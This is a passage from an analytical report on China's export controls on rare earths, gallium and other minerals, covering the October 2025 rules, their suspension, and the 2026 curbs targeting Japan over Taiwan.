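Customs officers added to the delays because they hold goods while questioning a declaration. The president of Mag Ever, a Tokyo magnet company, described confusion, with officials sometimes demanding permission for magnets that contained no controlled rare earths, according to M Report's *China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Threaten Japan's Economic Security and Supply Chains*. In June the Japanese Chamber of Commerce and Industry in China asked for standard forms and faster reviews. Its president, Tetsuro Homma, said the controls were already straining Japanese manufacturers in China, according to Caixin's *Japan's Business Leaders Call on China to Streamline Rare Earth Export Rules*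 (2025).

The worst of this shortage was brief. Under the separate curbs on Japan, China's magnet exports to the country fell to 111 tonnes in July 2026, 52.2% less than a year earlier. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* called that the steepest fall since June 2025, which implies that shipments had also more than halved that month. By the same figures, shipments were about 232 tonnes in July 2025. They reached nearly 256 tonnes in August 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

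### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM issued six notices that went much further. Notices 55 to 58, issued jointly with customs, cover superhard materials, rare-earth processing equipment, five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), and certain lithium batteries and graphite anode materials. Notice 62 restricts rare-earth technology, and Notice 61 applies to goods outside China.

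MOFCOM said that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users, sometimes after processing them, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). The notices came ten days after the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least 50% owned by companies on the list. Notice 61 contains a similar 50% rule, which Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) interprets as a direct response.

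MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) requires a foreign company to obtain a Chinese licence before it exports certain foreign-made goods to a third country. The goods are samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, parts and modules that contain such magnets, and a list of sputtering targets. They need a licence if

value of listed Chinese rare earths ÷ value of the item ≥ 0.1%.

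Only 13 metals, alloys and oxides count towards the value threshold. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, is not among them. Chinese-made magnets and targets need a licence for re-export whatever their share of the value, and so do listed goods that a foreign factory makes from Chinese rare earths with Chinese rare-earth technology.

Lawyers and journalists disagreed about what the rule covered. Jones Day described it as a control on magnets and targets. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* described it as also covering motors, chips and telecoms equipment. The notice supports a reading between these two, because it lists parts and modules but not finished machines. However, exporters must give each customer a declaration of compliance, and MOFCOM's template for it extends the 0.1% test to any independently usable product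 that the customer builds from a controlled part.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for military uses and for companies on its export control list or watch list. It would review case by case goods used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. The review also covers production and test equipment and materials for those chips, and AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that these categories closely follow the American chip controls. The layer count matters most for Samsung's and SK Hynix's NAND flash. HBM stacks far fewer layers, though a plant that makes it might still need controlled equipment.

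### A chipmaking tool as an example

Suppose a Japanese company sells an etching machine to a NAND plant in South Korea for $5 million. The machine has 20 motors, each containing a kilogram of Japanese-made neodymium magnet. Chinese dysprosium, which costs $300 per kilogram, makes up 3% of each magnet. The company later ships one motor as a spare part for $2,000. These figures are all assumptions.

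| Item shipped | Price | Chinese dysprosium | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | $5,000,000 | 600 g, worth $180 | 0.0036% |
| One spare motor | $2,000 | 30 g, worth $9 | 0.45% |

The machine is far below the threshold, which it would reach only if it contained $5,000 worth of listed rare earths. The motor is at more than four times the threshold. Tripling the price of dysprosium would not change either result. The rule would therefore affect spare parts and repairs more than sales of new machines, although a plant that cannot replace a motor may be unable to use the whole machine.

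The licence for the motor would then depend on what the plant makes. MOFCOM would review the application case by case if the plant makes NAND with 300 layers, but the ordinary procedure would apply if it makes an older product with 200 layers. In both cases the Japanese company would have to tell the Chinese ministry who its customer is and what the motor is for, which is commercially sensitive information.

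### Security measures or retaliation

MOFCOM defended the October rules as a lawful refinement of its export control system. It said export controls were not bans, that it had notified other governments in advance, and that "all applications of compliant export for civil use can get approval". It also accused Washington of a double standard, since the American control list has more than 3,000 items and China's about 900, and the lowest American content threshold is zero. Chinese analysts made a similar case about gallium and germanium in The Manila Times (2024). They attributed the drop in exports partly to review times and denied that China was targeting any country.

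The timing counts against this account. The graphite controls and both sets of rare-earth rules each followed an American measure within weeks, and the December 2024 ban followed one within a day. The antimony controls are the exception, and the gallium controls are ambiguous. China may have prepared the rules long before and waited for an occasion to issue them, but the choice of occasion would still be political. A control can also be both lawful and retaliatory, because Article 48 of the Export Control Law expressly permits reciprocal measures.

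Licence outcomes are more mixed. MOFCOM approved civilian exports, and the recovery of gallium exports in late 2023 and magnet exports in mid-2025 is evidence against a general embargo. But the effects differed by country. The gallium and germanium licensing rules formally applied to all countries, yet China shipped neither metal directly to the United States in the year before it banned such exports. American buyers may have turned to refiners elsewhere, which would partly explain the lack of direct shipments. In the first half of 2026, China's magnet exports reached a record while shipments to the United States remained restricted, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026).

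China has also bargained with the licences. In October 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson offered to keep easing rare-earth approvals for Europe and hoped that Europe would in turn help resolve licence cases involving Chinese organisations, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The suspensions are stronger evidence that China uses the controls as leverage, because it had little reason to pause the October rules as part of a trade truce if they were urgently needed to keep rare earths from foreign armies. The security explanation is most convincing for the ban on American military users, which China kept in force throughout.

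### What applies in December 2026

China suspended the October 2025 rules on 7 November 2025, before the 0.1% threshold was due to take effect on 1 December. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists all six notices as covered. On 24 November China did the same for the second clause of the December 2024 ban, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

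| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to other US buyers | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium products | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
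| October 2025 rules, including the 0.1% threshold | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The third-country clause still applies to the part of the December ban that remains in force. A South Korean refiner may therefore sell Chinese gallium to a civilian American chipmaker if its end-use promise allows the sale, but not to a buyer that will use it for the US military. Japanese buyers also face separate restrictions that China introduced in January 2026, which neither suspension affects.

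If China lets the first suspension lapse, Japanese and South Korean exporters could need Chinese licences for parts made outside China from 11 January. Exporters of complex products would have little time to trace the rare earths in them, so cautious companies have to keep collecting origin data from their suppliers while the rule is suspended.

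## Warnings to Japan and the export curbs of 2026

China has imposed its recent mineral controls through published notices. But in September 2010, when Japanese companies first lost access to Chinese rare earths, China announced nothing, and scholars still disagree about whether it imposed an embargo.

### The 2010 rare-earth stoppage

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later Japanese companies began reporting that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, cite a manufacturing executive in China whom customs officials had told to halt exports until 29 September. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Some shipments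 resumed several days later, but delays continued until mid-November.

In October METI surveyed 152 companies about the problem. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) states that 66 replied, and that all 31 rare earth traders among them reported difficulties. Of these traders, 45% said officials had stopped their goods in the customs area, and 35% said customs had refused them export licences. China's premier, Wen Jiabao, denied any obstruction. His commerce minister had already suggested on television that Chinese companies might be pausing shipments out of patriotism.

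Sceptics point to China's export quotas. In July 2010, two months before the collision, China cut its quota for the rest of the year by 72%, so Japanese buyers would have faced shortages and higher prices anyway. Vekasi cites Johnston (2013), who argued that the disruptions in Japan's imports did not fit an embargo, and Hagström (2012), who noted that rare earths had been a serious grievance before that autumn. Some shipments to the United States and Europe were also delayed.

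Wang and colleagues reply that the trade statistics are too coarse to settle the matter. Monthly totals combine scarce heavy rare earths with cheap light ones, and they can hide an interruption that began late in September. Industry observers at the time did not expect producers to exhaust their quotas until late October, and traders said that even producers with plenty of quota left had held back. The quota cut can explain high prices, but not why customs practice changed two days after Japan extended the captain's detention. An informal but deliberate stoppage seems the most likely explanation, and the People's Daily more or less admitted one in a 2012 article.

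China got the captain back but made no progress on the islands. When the dispute flared up again in 2012, Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) noted that China had not repeated the stoppage as of October.

Within two weeks, Japan was looking for other suppliers and negotiating with Mongolia over new mines. Vekasi measured the diversity of each country's suppliers with an index that runs from 0, for a single supplier, towards 1, for many. Japan's score rose from about 0.2 in 2005–2009 to about 0.6. The American score also rose, but it fell back to about 0.4 in 2013–2014. Both countries faced the same Chinese quotas and prices, so Vekasi attributes Japan's greater effort to the political pressure. Japan also imported more rare earths than any other country, which gave it a stronger commercial reason to diversify. However, demand has outpaced the new supply, and Japan's dependence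 on China has risen again to around 70%, according to an estimate by the Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese think tank, cited in *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*.

### Objections and a reported threat

China publicly objected to Japan's chip controls from the start. In April 2023 its foreign minister, Qin Gang, urged his visiting Japanese counterpart not to help the United States suppress China's chip industry. When METI published its equipment rules that May, MOFCOM called them an abuse of export controls and reserved the right to respond, without specifying how.

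By 2024 Washington wanted Japan to tighten its export controls further, above all by stopping repairs to restricted machines already in China. Leonard and colleagues reported in Bloomberg on 2 September, citing unnamed sources, that senior Chinese officials had privately threatened severe retaliation if Japan placed new limits on selling or servicing chipmaking equipment. The article does not report that the officials specified what form the retaliation would take.

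The fear that China would cut off minerals came from Toyota, and it was reasonable given the events of 2010 and China's 2023 controls on gallium, germanium and graphite. But the report is evidence of what Toyota expected, and Chinese officials may never have mentioned minerals. Toyota's spokesperson said only that the company constantly considers the best way to procure what it needs. The Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to technology blockades in general but did not address the reported meetings.

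American officials took the mineral risk seriously and were working with Japan on a strategy to secure adequate supplies. They were confident of an agreement on chip controls by the end of 2024. They had so far refrained from using the foreign direct product rule against Japan but would not rule it out, so Japan had to weigh that threat against China's. Tokyo Electron's shares fell by as much as 1.9% on the news.

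### Japan's controls of 2025

In January 2025 Japan proposed export controls on more than ten further types of chip-related goods. It also added several Chinese companies to its End-User List, a register of foreign buyers that raise security concerns. MOFCOM said it hoped Japan would listen to industry during the public consultation, and that China would "retain the right to take necessary countermeasures" (CGTN, *China criticizes Japan's semiconductor export control measures*). China also had a grievance over sanctions that Japan had announced earlier that month on 18 Chinese companies it accused of helping Russia evade sanctions (Wong, *China urges Japan to rethink planned hi-tech export bans*).

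Japan adopted the controls on 3 April and applied them from 28 May. They cover certain chip-testing equipment, photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits), annealing machines and tools that reduce lithography errors. MOFCOM urged Japan the same day to correct its wrongdoing and promised "necessary measures", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025).

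China does not appear to have adopted any measure expressly in response to Japan's decision. The closest was the rare-earth licensing of 4 April, which took effect a day after that decision and contributed to shortages at Japanese factories. But it applied to every country, and MOFCOM introduced it during a tariff dispute with the United States. China had known of Japan's plan since January and could have welcomed the extra effect on Japan, but the notice contains no evidence of this.

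### The curbs over Taiwan

In November 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in parliament that an attack on Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response if it threatened Japan's survival. On 4 December MOFCOM warned that China would "firmly take necessary measures" if Japan persisted. The ministry had used almost the same words about chip controls in April, but this time it acted within five weeks.

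On 6 January 2026, MOFCOM prohibited exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for Japanese military uses, and to anyone else whose use of them could strengthen Japan's military. The ministry cited Takaichi's remarks as the reason. *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026) reports that China did not specify the items. The ban also has a third-country clause.

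The last category of buyer makes the ban hard to predict. For example, if a Japanese company makes both car electronics and military radar, its Chinese supplier would have to persuade MOFCOM that a shipment of gallium is for the car electronics.

MOFCOM then named individual buyers. On 24 February it put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding company, on its export control list and another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on its watch list. On 29 June it added 20 more to each list. The additions to the export control list included the National Institute for Defense Studies and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Exporters who supply a company on the watch list must promise in writing that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military.

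MOFCOM said the February listings were meant to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and pursuit of nuclear weapons. In June it accused Japan of deploying offensive weapons and launching offensive missiles overseas. It did not mention chip controls in either explanation. Chinese authorities also enforced the export curbs against individuals. In May they detained two Japanese people who worked for the Fuji Electric group and accused them of trying to remove rare-earth products from China.

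### A chip-chemical case

On 7 January, the day after the dual-use ban, MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, which chipmakers use to deposit thin films. In its preliminary ruling of 7 September, MOFCOM found dumping margins of 80.8% to 99.2%, a measure of how far export prices fall below normal prices. Importers have had to pay deposits since 8 September, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026).

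*China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty* (Stan, 2026) interprets the deposits as a way to squeeze chip supply without export controls. The timing supports that interpretation, but there is also an ordinary commercial motive. MOFCOM said Chinese producers had requested the investigation, and *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS boosts local chip* (Li, 2026) suggests the deposits could push Chinese chip plants towards domestic suppliers. The deposits also make imports more expensive for those plants.

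### What China stopped and what it still sold

Shipments of several materials to Japan stopped almost completely, according to Chinese customs data, although MOFCOM said that the listings would not affect normal trade. The gallium figures in the table come from Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026). The yttrium figures come from a Kyodo report relayed by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 in *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026). The rest come from The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), News On Japan and China Economic Review.

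| Material | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | None from January to May |
| Yttrium oxide | 18 tonnes from January to September, against 887 a year earlier |
| Tungsten carbide | None from February to July |
| Unwrought tungsten | Down 94.7% in August from a year earlier |
| Gallium | None from January to April, then 6,000 kg in May |
| Rare-earth magnets | 111 tonnes in July (down 52.2%), 212 tonnes in August (down 17.1%) |
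| Light rare earths | No major disruption by June |

The yttrium figures are the clearest evidence that China singled out Japan. China's total yttrium oxide exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, which implies about 1,262 tonnes a year earlier. Exports to countries other than Japan rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. China therefore had yttrium to sell, and it sold more to Germany and South Korea, among others. Japan's military is unlikely to have accounted for nearly all of the 887 tonnes that Japan had bought the year before, so the curbs must have affected civilian buyers. Makers of chipmaking equipment also need yttrium, so a dispute over Taiwan can still hurt the industry that Japan's chip controls regulate.

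Some Japanese buyers probably found yttrium elsewhere. Japan imported 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026, down 74%, according to Finance Ministry figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). That is far more than China shipped there directly, although the two countries may classify yttrium products differently. Yttrium cost $1,150–1,175 per kilogram outside China, compared with $9 in China, according to Наумова (2026) in *FT*.

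Chinese and Japanese figures for dysprosium differ slightly. China recorded no exports to Japan after October 2025, but Japan recorded no imports from China in only four of the first six months of 2026, which implies that small amounts arrived in March and April. Both sets of figures still indicate a severe shortage. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82%, to 13 tonnes.

Reports on germanium disagree. Nurmamat wrote in June that China was still withholding it from Japan, while Japan Today found no significant change in July.

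China reduced magnet exports later and less severely. They peaked at 305 tonnes in November 2025, the month of Takaichi's remarks, and December's 280 tonnes was still 31.4% more than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China Rare-Earth Exports to US, Japan Fell in December* (2026). They did not fall steeply until May 2026. China may also be helping its own magnet industry by selling finished magnets while withholding the dysprosium and terbium that Japanese companies need to make them.

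### The cost to Japanese companies

The curbs forced Japanese companies to use up stocks and look for substitutes. Sumitomo Electric, a major buyer of tungsten, called for talks with the Chinese government if the situation continued. Its chairman, Masayoshi Matsumoto, told Bloomberg in June that losing Chinese supplies would "definitely" cause problems for Japanese manufacturing. Carmakers depend on tungsten for precision tools, and the car industry accounts for about a tenth of Japan's economy.

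Recycling has reduced the impact of the curbs. About 70% of the tungsten material that Mitsubishi Materials uses is recycled, and the company wants to reach 100% by 2030, according to The Straits Times. Some materials are harder to replace. In November a large maker of electronic components told Kyodo that it was relying on stocks to keep production going and was finding new supplies increasingly hard to buy.

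In October the Financial Times reported warnings from Japanese officials and trading executives that a yttrium shortage could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied that yttrium was about to run out. The warnings may have been partly a plea for help, because Japanese officials were asking Washington to persuade China to ease its export controls. Kyodo reported that the Trump administration had asked China to ship more to Japan as well as to the United States.

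The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded on 21 October that the controls were lawful and aimed to prevent Japan from remilitarising or acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

Japan is again trying to reduce its dependence. It joined a G7 pledge to obtain no more than 60% of its rare earths from any one country by 2030, and its finance minister said price floors and trade measures were under consideration. It has sought supplies from the United States, Australia and Vietnam, but Nikkei reported in August that these did not yet form a stable system.

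### Was the 2024 warning credible?

The 2026 curbs arguably prove that Japan was right to fear the threat reported in 2024. China withheld minerals that carmakers need, much as Toyota had predicted, and continued for months even as it lost sales and Japan sought other suppliers. China now also has a ban, two lists and a third-country clause aimed at Japan. If Japan adopted a new chip control, MOFCOM could add Tokyo Electron to a list without waiting for a new law.

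The curbs may instead show that China reserves this kind of retaliation for disputes over Taiwan. Japan extended its chip controls in 2025, after the private threat and a public warning, but China took no measures aimed at Japan until Takaichi spoke about Taiwan. MOFCOM promised "necessary measures" in both disputes but took them only in the one over Taiwan.

This second explanation fits the record better, but Japan's 2025 controls were an imperfect test of the threat. They added goods to the control list, whereas the reported threat also concerned servicing, so Japan may not have taken the step that worried China most. China also had less need to punish Japan separately in April 2025, because its new rare-earth licensing requirements were already hurting Japanese factories.

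China has also shown some restraint over Taiwan. The Straits Times judged that the curbs seemed designed to cause targeted pain without provoking the United States, and that they were less severe than the 2010 stoppage. However, they have lasted much longer. China resumed gallium exports in May, when Japan was the only foreign buyer, which suggests that it was still willing to approve some large shipments.

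The pressure has not changed Japan's declared position on Taiwan. Takaichi refused to retract her remarks, and at the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen she said there had been "no change whatsoever" in the policy Japan set out in a 1972 communiqué, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). In that communiqué, Japan said it understood and respected China's position that Taiwan is part of China. Takaichi and Xi Jinping shook hands twice at the summit but held no formal talks. Reports on the dispute mention no Japanese concession on chip controls, and MOFCOM did not ask for one when it explained the curbs.
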